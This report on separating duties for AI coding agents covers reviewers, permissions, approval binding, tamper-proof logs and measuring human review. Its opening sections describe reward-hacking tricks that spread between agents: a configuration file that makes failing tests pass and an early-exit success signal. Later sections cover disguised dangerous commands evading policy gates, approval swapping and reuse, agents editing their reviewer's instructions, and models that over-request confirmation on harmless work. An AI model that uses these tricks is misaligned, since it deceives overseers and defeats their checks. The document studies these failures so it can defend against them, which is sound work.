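Different models can also come to share an error by reading each other's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models on contest problems with tests they could cheat. One resulting agent mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests show as passed, while another mostly ended the test program early with a signal that meant success.

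The researchers then took other models, which had no such training, showed them some of these agents' passing submissions as examples from a teammate, and gave them new problems. The table shows how often these models used one of the tricks after seeing ten examples.

| Model that saw the examples | After examples with the configuration file | After examples with the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
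| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test equipment, while a command to exit has no obvious use in solving the problem. A low rate on the first attempt could also be misleading. After ten examples with the configuration file, GPT-5.5 used a trick in 24.9% of the cases where it had already failed once and received the test results.

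The tricks spread through shared code, a shared memory of past attempts, and written plans that one agent prepared for another. In some chains of agents, the tricks persisted after the original cheating agent had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, comments justifying the early exit became more common and more persuasive as the work passed from one agent to the next, so a checker that reads such comments is reading arguments for accepting the fault.

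Hu and colleagues tested two remedies in teams where a cheating agent wrote the plans. Asking the coding agent to review its own work reduced cheating in every model, although most still cheated sometimes. A separate checking agent that could accept or reject each submission blocked most of the tricks. But most checking agents accepted more tricks when they could see that the submission had passed its tests, and even the strictest rejected some honest solutions.

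The researchers trained the first agents in conditions that produced cheating, so these rates measure what can happen once an agent has learned to cheat, not how often cheating would start in a company's workflow. They still support keeping the maker's comments and test results from a checking agent until it has reached its own verdict. In practice, agents that their operators believed to be isolated have communicated with one another, so agents in separate conversations also need separate folders and memories.

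Hu and colleagues used a program instead of a model to find out which submissions were genuine. It ran each solution in a separate process, called the required function directly and compared the answers as text. Neither the configuration file, the early exit nor a persuasive comment could make a solution pass this check. The company can use the same kind of check on its own agents' work.

### Ranking the checkers

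No study has compared every kind of checker on the same work, so the order in this table is a judgement. The checkers listed first are those likely to catch the most mistakes that the maker would miss.

| Rank | Checker | What it adds | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic check against answers from outside the maker, such as an invoice or held-out tests based on the contracts | Does not depend on the maker's reading of the task | Cases that the outside answers don't cover |
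| 2 | Person who did not direct the maker and consults separate evidence | Knowledge that nobody wrote down, including whether the specification is right | False beliefs that the staff share |
| 3 | Different model in a new conversation, with separate evidence | Removes self-attribution bias and some shared errors | Mistakes common to many models, especially on edge cases |
| 4 | Automatic check against general rules, such as a security scanner | Finds known kinds of fault in the same way every time | Whether the program does what the company wants |
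| 5 | Same model in a new conversation, with separate evidence | Removes self-attribution bias | The model's usual misreadings |
| 6 | Automatic tests that the maker wrote | Catches slips and later breakage | Any misreading that the tests repeat |
| 7 | Same model in the same conversation | Catches some slips | Many of the faults it has just made |

Macedo proposes ranking checks by how far an agent can work without supervision, which puts a person last, below a model's opinion. But Macedo agrees that if a model has to judge the work, it should be a different model from the one that produced it.

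The evidence a checker sees can also change its place in the table. A different model that sees only the coding agent's summary and a passing test result has little chance of finding a misreading, and would belong near the bottom. The coding agent's own model, in a new conversation with the full contract terms, might well do better. If a company can afford only one improvement to its reviewing agent, it should supply better evidence rather than a second model.

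In the late-fee case, the finance manager's test for payment on 30 June would catch the fault every time, while another company's model might miss it. A security scanner would pass the code, because charging customers a day early is not a security flaw.

The error calculation suggests that the invoicing company gains most by combining checks that fail for different reasons. Its build server can run the general checks and the held-out tests first, since they take up nobody's time. A reviewing agent on a different model then receives the contract terms, the old code and the proposed change in a new conversation, without the coding agent's explanation. Tom looks at the change himself before reading the reviewing agent's comments, so that they don't shape his first impression.

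## Enforcing the separation in permissions and approvals

Telling an agent not to approve its own work does not separate duties, because an agent that ignores the instruction can still make a change and approve it. In the repaired allocation for the invoicing program, Tom approves changes instead of the coding agent. To enforce this, the code platform and the operating system have to block any attempt to bypass his approval.

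### When the rule is only in the prompt

Jing told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then decided five times how to handle each of 150 requested operations. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous ones, such as deleting protected files.

That figure counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent would grant its own request. This is reasonable for an agent working unattended overnight. But a model that stops to ask a person has followed its instructions, so the rate would be lower if someone were there to answer.

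The models were also inconsistent. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright and treated "please execute this" as authorisation, while DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its decisions on harmless operations. A company that relied on such a prompt could not tell an auditor which actions need approval.

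### Moving the decision outside the model

Jing's system places four roles between the agent and the computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate then allows the action, refuses it or asks a person to decide, and it treats no reply as a refusal. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules and no language model. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log.

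Jing compared eight versions of the system, from no controls to the full design, on 313 cases. The cases were 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 disguised dangerous ones, 31 attempts to alter or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns such as a missing policy file. The table shows five of the versions. Its last column covers the 117 disguised operations that could run.

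| Version | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100% | 98.3% |
| Rules that check the text of each command | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| All four roles, with a check that approved files are unchanged | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 23.0% | 7.7% |

A sandbox limits which files a program can change, whatever commands it runs. Using the sandbox alone reduced the success rate of disguised attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. The sandbox blocks the effect of a dangerous action, whereas the gate has to recognise the action from how the agent expresses it.

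The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that tested it (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close, but the simulation did not predict any of those five, so it is a poor guide to which attacks a company should worry about.

The system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 ordinary operations (11.1%). The gate refused none of them. Jing traces the refusals to a temporary area where the gate allowed work but the sandbox blocked it. A company can avoid many of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of permitted folders.

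The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested their own system on a single Windows computer, using cases they had made themselves. The results support putting controls outside the model, but because the study excludes collusion between agents, they don't show whether a checker agent would resist a maker agent that was trying to get a change approved.

Eisenach and colleagues built L3M, a system that shows a model only the tools its permissions cover. They proved mathematically that certain checks in the software behave as intended, including one that stops an agent from giving a helper it starts more authority than its own. They don't claim to have proved the whole system safe, and their experiments measured cost, not resistance to attack.

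Agents solved considerably fewer tasks under these restrictions. The experiments used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands, with three attempts at each. Agents that could run any command in L3M's restricted shell solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Agents limited to actions that the system could undo or had bounded in advance solved 27.0%. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%, although Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M for performance. A company should expect strict limits to rule out some useful work, and should loosen them for particular tasks rather than remove them altogether.

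### Separate accounts

Each agent needs its own account, so that the company can limit what the agent does and identify its actions in the log. The account should also be tied to whoever directs the agent. GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, combines the agent's identity and that person's in a single credential. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent can then do only what its own account and the person who started it are both allowed to do. For example, a junior engineer can't use an agent to reach a project they aren't allowed to access themselves.

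Scheduled work is harder to handle because nobody starts each task. GitHub attributes the work to whoever created the automation and bars that person from approving the resulting pull requests. GitLab runs scheduled automations without a human user, so the company should name an owner for each schedule and apply the same rule itself.

GitHub also restricts its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent can push changes to only one branch (a separate line of work on the code), and it cannot approve or merge a pull request.

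### Files and settings the agent must not change

An agent should not have write access to the tests used to evaluate it, the settings for those tests or the policy files. ImpossibleBench found that making tests read-only can prevent a good deal of tampering.

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes two ways to protect such files. An administrator can reject every push that changes a listed file, or require a named team to approve any pull request that changes one. The second option lets the agent propose a correction to a faulty test, but the build server must take the official tests from the main branch. Otherwise, it would check the agent's code against tests the agent had edited.

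Test results need protection too. On GitHub, any person or program with write permission can mark a required check as passed, unless an administrator has specified which application must report it. Without that setting, an agent with write permission could mark the check as passed without tampering with a test. The invoicing company should accept results only from its build server.

The company should protect the reviewing agent's instruction files, which are easy to overlook, the same way it protects its tests. GitHub's Copilot reviewer used to read its instructions from the branch that a change would be merged into. It now reads them from the branch under review, so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them. The coding agent can therefore change what its reviewer looks for, perhaps by accident, by editing a file such as AGENTS.md.

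GitHub also does not run the automatic build and test steps on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access approves them. Administrators can turn this off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the project or reach its stored passwords.

### Whether the person who assigned the work may approve it

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a project requires approvals, someone who asks Copilot's agent for a pull request can't count their own approval towards the required number. If Priya assigns the agent a task in such a project, Tom or another colleague must approve the result. This agrees with the rule that Priya and her agent are one party.

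The rule has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals. Priya could then review the agent's work and merge it alone.

GitLab enforces the same separation differently. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a page for its developers, states that the author of a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) must always be the human user, even when an agent created it, and gives segregation of duties as a reason. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* lists an option that stops authors from approving their own requests, and another that stops anyone who added code to a request from approving it. According to *Merge request approvals*, a company that runs its own copy of GitLab can enforce both options for every project, so that project maintainers can't loosen them.

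These protections depend on the platform linking the agent's work to the person who directed it. If an engineer runs another company's agent under the engineer's own account, the pull request belongs to the engineer, who cannot approve it. If the agent has its own account, the platform may treat the engineer as an unrelated reviewer. Before relying on the approval rule, the company should have an engineer direct an agent to make a harmless change and then try to approve it.

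Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an AI agent, Copilot's reviewer, submit approvals that count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's coding agent.

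GitHub did not specify in its announcement whether Copilot's approval counts on the coding agent's pull requests. If it counts, Priya could assign the coding agent a task and get the only required approval from another Copilot agent, which takes its instructions from the branch it is reviewing. No second person would be involved. The invoicing company could reasonably let Copilot approve changes to help pages, but not changes to tax or late fees.

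### Tying the approval to what the reviewer saw

Tom might approve a harmless change, and the agent might then add something else before the merge. Approval binding prevents this by tying his approval to the exact content he reviewed. The software computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the content does, and stores it with the approval. Just before merging, it computes the hash again and stops if the two hashes differ.

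A hash protects only what it covers. An early version of Jing's system hashed the description of an approved action but not the file that the action would run, so an attacker could get approval and then swap the file. In a live test, two of seven kinds of alteration deleted a decoy file. After Jing extended the check to the file's contents, none of the seven ran. Across the 31 cases of altered or misused approvals, a second check by the executor raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

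When a person approves a program's build instructions in Eisenach and colleagues' L3M, the hash covers the instructions, any files they include and the scripts they call. If it covered only the instructions, a script could change without changing the hash. Any edit withdraws the approval, and the build won't run until a person approves it again.

L3M extends the idea to the builder and runner agents described earlier. The parent agent that started them identifies the finished program to the runner by its hash. The runner can run only that exact version, so no party both writes and runs the same code. This separation is optional, and L3M allows one agent to have both powers.

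An administrator has to turn on the GitHub setting that records the set of changes each reviewer approved and cancels the approval if that set changes. Another setting keeps old approvals but requires that someone other than the last person who pushed code approve the result. The second setting saves time on large pull requests with many reviewers, but GitHub considers cancelling old approvals safer for teams worried about someone adding unapproved content.

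A reviewer's objection also needs protection, because anyone with write permission can normally dismiss a blocking review if the reviewer is unavailable. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a newer setting that limits this power to chosen people, teams or applications. The coding agent and Priya should not be among them.

### Using each approval once

An approval that matches the content can still do harm if someone uses it twice. Suppose a manager approves a £48,000 payment to a supplier and an agent submits the same payment again the next day. The content is identical, so the hash matches, and the supplier receives £96,000.

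The remedy is to make each approval valid for only one use. Jing's system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval before this change and 100% after it. The executor itself marks the approval as used, because if a separate program did this and failed, the approval would remain valid without anyone noticing.

Jing found both approval defects by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. A third defect made the system reject every request of two kinds, which looked like caution. The invoicing company should therefore test its controls by altering a file after approval, using an approval twice, and confirming that a legitimate request still goes through.

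### A log the agent cannot alter

The log should record who assigned the task, which agent did it, the hash of the result, who approved it and what the system then did. According to GitHub, Copilot's agent provides part of this record by signing its commits (saved sets of changes), naming the person who requested the work as co-author and linking to a record of its session.

A log can lose entries even if nobody tampers with it. In Jing's system, several programs sometimes wrote to the log at the same moment and overwrote one another's entries:

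| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

At the highest rate, a company that logged 1,000 events would lose about 313 of them, and an auditor would have no sign that they had existed. Jing fixed the fault by making the programs take turns. The system then lost no records in five repeated tests at each level, but each write took about four and a half times as long.

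L3M avoids the conflict by having a single process write each agent's log. It also records each action before starting it. If the system crashes partway through an action, the log shows the action without a result, and someone can check whether it took place. If L3M logged actions only after they finished, a crash might leave no record of them.

Jing's system also skipped damaged entries without warning until a separate check began counting them. To look for both problems, a company's security team could compare the versions that the deployment system installed with the approvals in the log every night, much as accountants reconcile a bank statement. An installation without an approval means that either a record is missing or somebody bypassed the process.

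The system should also stop if it can't write to the log. When Jing deliberately caused failures, including an unwritable log, the tested system stopped only 87.5% of the time.

### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose the invoicing company wants to fix the program that charges late fees on the due date. The company uses GitHub and Copilot's coding agent and has turned on the settings described above.

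1. Priya assigns the task. The agent works under its own account, and GitHub records her as co-author.
2. The agent corrects the code on its own branch and adds three tests. It also tries to edit the finance manager's acceptance test, but GitHub rejects the push. The agent removes that edit and explains the problem in the pull request.
3. Tom checks that the agent has not changed the build steps, then lets them run. The build server takes the frozen tests from the main branch and the held-out tests from a place the agent cannot read. GitHub accepts the result only from the build server.
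4. A reviewing agent comments on the code. Its comments do not count as an approval.
5. Tom reads the change and approves it, and GitHub records what he approved.
6. Priya notices a spelling mistake in the message to customers and asks the agent to correct it. The new commit cancels Tom's approval, and the build server runs the tests again. Tom reads the correction and approves the pull request a second time.
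7. Priya merges the change. GitHub first requires the branch to be up to date with the main branch, so the tests have covered the new code together with everyone else's recent work.
8. The build server produces the finished program and records its hash alongside Tom's approval.
9. The deployment system recomputes the hash, confirms that nobody has used the approval before, marks it as used and installs the program.
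10. GitHub, the build server and the deployment system each send their records to the security team's log, which neither Priya nor the agent can edit.

The company has to build steps 8 and 9 itself, because GitHub's pull-request rules don't cover anything after the merge. Without those two steps, someone with access to the build server could replace the finished program after Tom had approved the code.

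If the new version crashes that evening, the company needs to restore the old one quickly. It can approve that step in advance so that nobody has to wait for Tom. Reinstalling the crashed version would need a new approval, because the deployment system has already used the first one.

The agent could not have released the change, and Priya could not have done so alone. Tom could still have approved the change without reading it, because these controls record his decision but cannot make him review the code carefully.

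## Making human approval work and measuring whether it does

The invoicing company's log records Tom's approval of a change in the same way whether he studied it for half an hour or clicked the button without looking. His review can only work as a check if he has time to read the change, enough knowledge to recognise a fault, evidence not selected by the maker, and the power to refuse. Even then, the company has to measure what he catches, because studies of nurses, officials and programmers have found that a second person often adds less than expected.

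### What Tom needs

Suppose the company's agents now produce 40 changes a day and Tom has three hours for review. He can spend four and a half minutes on each, which is enough to read the title, see that the tests passed and approve.

More time would not help Tom if he lacked the right knowledge. He knows the invoicing code but may not know that customers who pay on the due date are on time. He needs to check the contract or ask the finance manager. The coding agent's own summary is a poor substitute because it will repeat anything the agent misread.

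Incentives and procedures can weaken a reviewer's power to refuse, even when the tool has a reject button. If managers judge engineers by how many pull requests they merge, each refusal lowers a colleague's count. If Priya can ask someone else after Tom refuses, his refusal only delays her by a few minutes. The company should record refusals and send a refused change back to the same reviewer, or to someone Priya did not choose.

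Approval becomes a habit because most of the work is fine. Each time Tom approves a change and nothing goes wrong, he has a reason to read the next one less closely, and nothing bad happens when he does. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, records a nurse explaining why they didn't repeat a check on a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

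### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, perhaps by holding up a syringe and saying "five millilitres, agreed?"

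In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were independent, according to the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Primed checks, in which one nurse shares information that could influence the other's check, did not reduce errors or their potential severity compared with a check by one nurse. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

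The results were better when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, with the odds of an error 29% lower than with a single check. Nurses who volunteer for a second check may be more careful in other ways, so the check itself may not explain the whole difference.

Staff shortages help explain why independent checks are rare. On the wards in the nurse's study, two people had to sign for each medicine, and a primed check was the quickest way to get the second signature. Zhao and colleagues also list interruptions, crowded medication rooms and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

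A check can fail even when the checkers examine the step that contains the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when nurses double-checked the medicine, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error.

Making checks independent may not be enough to solve the problem. A randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), found that independent checks helped experienced nurses detect more errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. The independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The paper also warns of social loafing, in which each person performs worse when working in a pair.

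*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed earlier studies and found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent from primed checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, gives this view some support. It linked double-checking to lower odds that a medication error caused harm.

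The hospital evidence therefore counts most strongly against primed checks, and checks of an agent's work are usually primed by default, because the pull request opens with the agent's explanation and passing test results. Tom can make his check more independent by writing down what the contract requires before he opens the pull request. For the late fee, he would write "paid on 30 June, no fee" and then look for the line of code that determines the fee.

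### Two officials and one bribe

A second person is also supposed to make dishonesty harder. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with a bribery game played for money over ten rounds:

1. A briber offers an official up to 12 units, and the experimenter triples the offer.
2. The official accepts or rejects it. An official who rejects the bribe keeps a third of the tripled sum, and the rest goes to the public.
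3. An official who accepted then chooses whether to deliver the favour. Delivering it costs the official 4 units, earns the briber 16 and costs the public 24.

The "public" was either four other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. In another version, two officials had to agree at steps 2 and 3. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. The honest choice then stood unless both favoured the corrupt one.

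Corrupt deals became more common when two officials had to agree, even when each received as much money as a single official would have. Giving each official a veto should have reduced corruption. If each would go along with a bribe half the time and they decided independently, both would agree only a quarter of the time. From the messages, Schikora concluded that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others. Pairs were also better at seeing that delivering favours would keep the bribes coming.

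Other experiments had different results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts two experiments in which the rule increased corruption and one in which it reduced it.

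Schikora's game also left out much of what deters a bank clerk. The officials in it could not report each other, and a fixed cost of 4 units represented the risk of punishment. The result is still a reason to be wary of letting the two parties settle a decision together. Tom should record his verdict before he discusses a change with Priya, and the company should rotate reviewers so that the same two people don't approve each other's work for years.

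### Permission prompts

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

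Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a model to classify each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

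Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. The decline over a session may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since testers who click quickly see more prompts. But even the early rate of 17% is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous.

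Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of them probably just wanted the work done another way. But users see a plan only once per task and have opinions about what it covers, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them over a single command. It seems sensible to let software handle routine commands and to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

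The person answering the prompt is usually the one directing the agent, so even a careful answer doesn't add a second party.

### More code than people can read

Reviewers of finished code face a slower version of the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

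The company reached its target after ten months, when output per active developer was 2.09 times its early 2025 level. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
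| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, about 65 of those 310 received a written comment, up from 39 of the original 100, and about 245 received none, up from 61.

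Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests with a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. The time to finish 90% of them peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human review, since its reviewers were no faster.

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that reversed an earlier change. The missing reviews may never have caught much, the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults, or more faults may have reached customers unnoticed. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the reviewers have become more lenient, and engineers only reverse a change after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues read the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage.

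This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet. Open repositories show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. For pull requests with such signs, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

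The study calls the most automated contributors fleet operators. By the end of the study period, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these contributors' pull requests, or about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. The rate for this group was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents explain at most part of the difference.

Reviewers may also give AI-assisted work from newcomers too little attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was the reverse for pull requests written without AI.

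### The dispute over Amazon's review rules

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper had also seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss them.

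Amazon rejected much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Amazon did tighten its reviews, according to NDTV, which cites internal documents seen by Business Insider. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. Both accounts can be true if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. Such a rule is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to work out how much an AI tool contributed.

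It is less clear that a senior engineer's signature would have prevented the wiki incident. A reviewer who consulted the same outdated page would have agreed with the mistake, much as Citibank's three approvers agreed about the payment fields. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a current source.

Restricting permissions would sometimes help more than adding a reviewer. A few weeks earlier, Amazon had disputed another *Financial Times* report, which linked a disruption to Amazon's cloud service to Kiro, the company's coding tool. Amazon blamed a user's error in configuring access controls, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*. If Amazon is right, narrower permissions could have limited the damage without anybody having to spot the error.

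### Fitting review into three hours

Spending 15 minutes on each of the invoicing company's 40 daily changes would take Tom ten hours, so he would have to rush or the company would have to hire another reviewer. Instead, he could examine all the dangerous changes properly and only a sample of the others.

| Work | Changes per day | Minutes each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 40 | 15 | 10 hours |
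| Review high-risk changes in full | 4 | 30 | 2 hours |
| Review one in ten of the other 36 | 3.6 on average | 15 | 54 minutes |
| High-risk changes plus the sample | 7.6 on average | | About 3 hours |

High-risk changes get twice as much review time as before, and total review time still falls by about 70%, but about 32 changes a day go out after automatic checks alone. If 1 in 20 of the lower-risk changes has a fault, there are 1.8 faulty changes a day, and the sample would include one only every five or six working days. The company can use the sample to estimate how common faults are, but reviewing it stops few of them, so the lower-risk group should contain only changes that the company can quickly reverse.

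Whoever sorts the changes by risk can decide which ones Tom sees, so the coding agent must not do it. The two administrators could keep a list of files that affect tax, fees, payments or access, and the code platform could send every change to those files for full review. An agent might still put a fee calculation in a file that isn't on the list, and the sample is one way to catch this. The build server should draw the sample at random after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor Priya can predict which changes Tom will read.

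Reducing human oversight can save considerable money. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls.

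### Planting faults to see what the checker catches

The company can plant known faults to measure the share that a reviewer catches, which it cannot learn from the approval log.

Suppose a member of the security team plants 20 faults over ten weeks among the high-risk changes, and Tom catches 14. His measured catch rate is 70%, but 20 faults are a small sample. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range:

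$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the measured rate (0.70), n is the number of planted faults (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so Tom may be catching five faults in six or only half of them. If he caught 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%, but planting 100 faults at two a week would take nearly a year. A company with several reviewers can pool their results to learn about the process sooner, although the average may hide one reviewer who catches very little.

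The overall rate can also hide a weakness at catching one kind of fault. *Opioid Room of Horrors* tested hospital staff in a simulation with planted errors and hazards. Participants handled a median of 6 out of 8 items correctly, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy and 63% noticed an expired drug. The company should therefore plant different kinds of fault, including misread contract terms, missing tests and changes that do more than described.

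Old mistakes, such as the late fee charged on the due date, make good seeded faults because they are realistic. An agent can produce other seeded faults, since Rajan showed that a model can write wrong code that passes its tests. If all the seeded faults are easier to catch than the real ones, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real faults.

The test must not harm customers. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so a wrong approval had no effect. For code, the security team can register the hash of each seeded change with the deployment system, which then blocks that change even if Tom approves it. Tom should know that the company plants faults but not when. If he misses several, his manager should first ask how much time he had and what evidence he saw, because reviewers who expect to be punished for a miss have a reason to reject anything unfamiliar.

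### Re-examining past approvals

Seeded faults measure how well Tom reviews, but not how many real faults he missed. To estimate that number, someone else has to re-examine a random sample of the changes he approved, with the contract and the code but without his comments.

Suppose the company examines 59 approved changes and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If 5% of all approvals were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 good ones in a row would be:

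$$(1-0.05)^{59}\approx 0.048$$

If the company checks 59 randomly chosen approved changes and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its approvals were wrong. If 5% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 59 changes would be just under 5%, while with 58 changes it would be slightly over 5%. To support a limit of 1%, the company would need 299 changes without an error. If it found one error among the 59, the limit would rise from 5% to just under 8%.

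A limit of 5% may still allow too many faults. At 40 changes a day, the company approves about 800 in a month of 20 working days, and 5% of those is 40 faulty changes. A wrong tax rule is much worse than a wrong spelling, so the company should sample the high-risk changes separately. At four a day, there are 80 high-risk changes a month, and the company could examine 59 of them without much trouble.

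The calculation also assumes that the second examiner finds every error. If they catch only 70%, a clean sample of 59 supports a limit of about 7% instead of 5%. The sample must be random too, so the calculation doesn't apply if Tom chooses which approvals to re-examine or leaves out the ones he was unsure about.

### Why a low refusal rate is ambiguous

The refusal rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the code platform already records it. It depends on the maker as well as the checker:

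$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

Here r is the share of changes the checker refuses, e is the share of changes with a fault, d is the share of those faults the checker catches, and f is the share of good changes the checker refuses.

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches faults. Two teams' reviewers might each check 1,000 changes and refuse 10 (1%), all of them faulty. If the first team submitted only those 10 faulty changes and the second submitted 100, the first reviewer caught every fault and the second approved 90 faulty changes. A high refusal rate is just as ambiguous, because the reviewer may be catching many faults or sending back good work.

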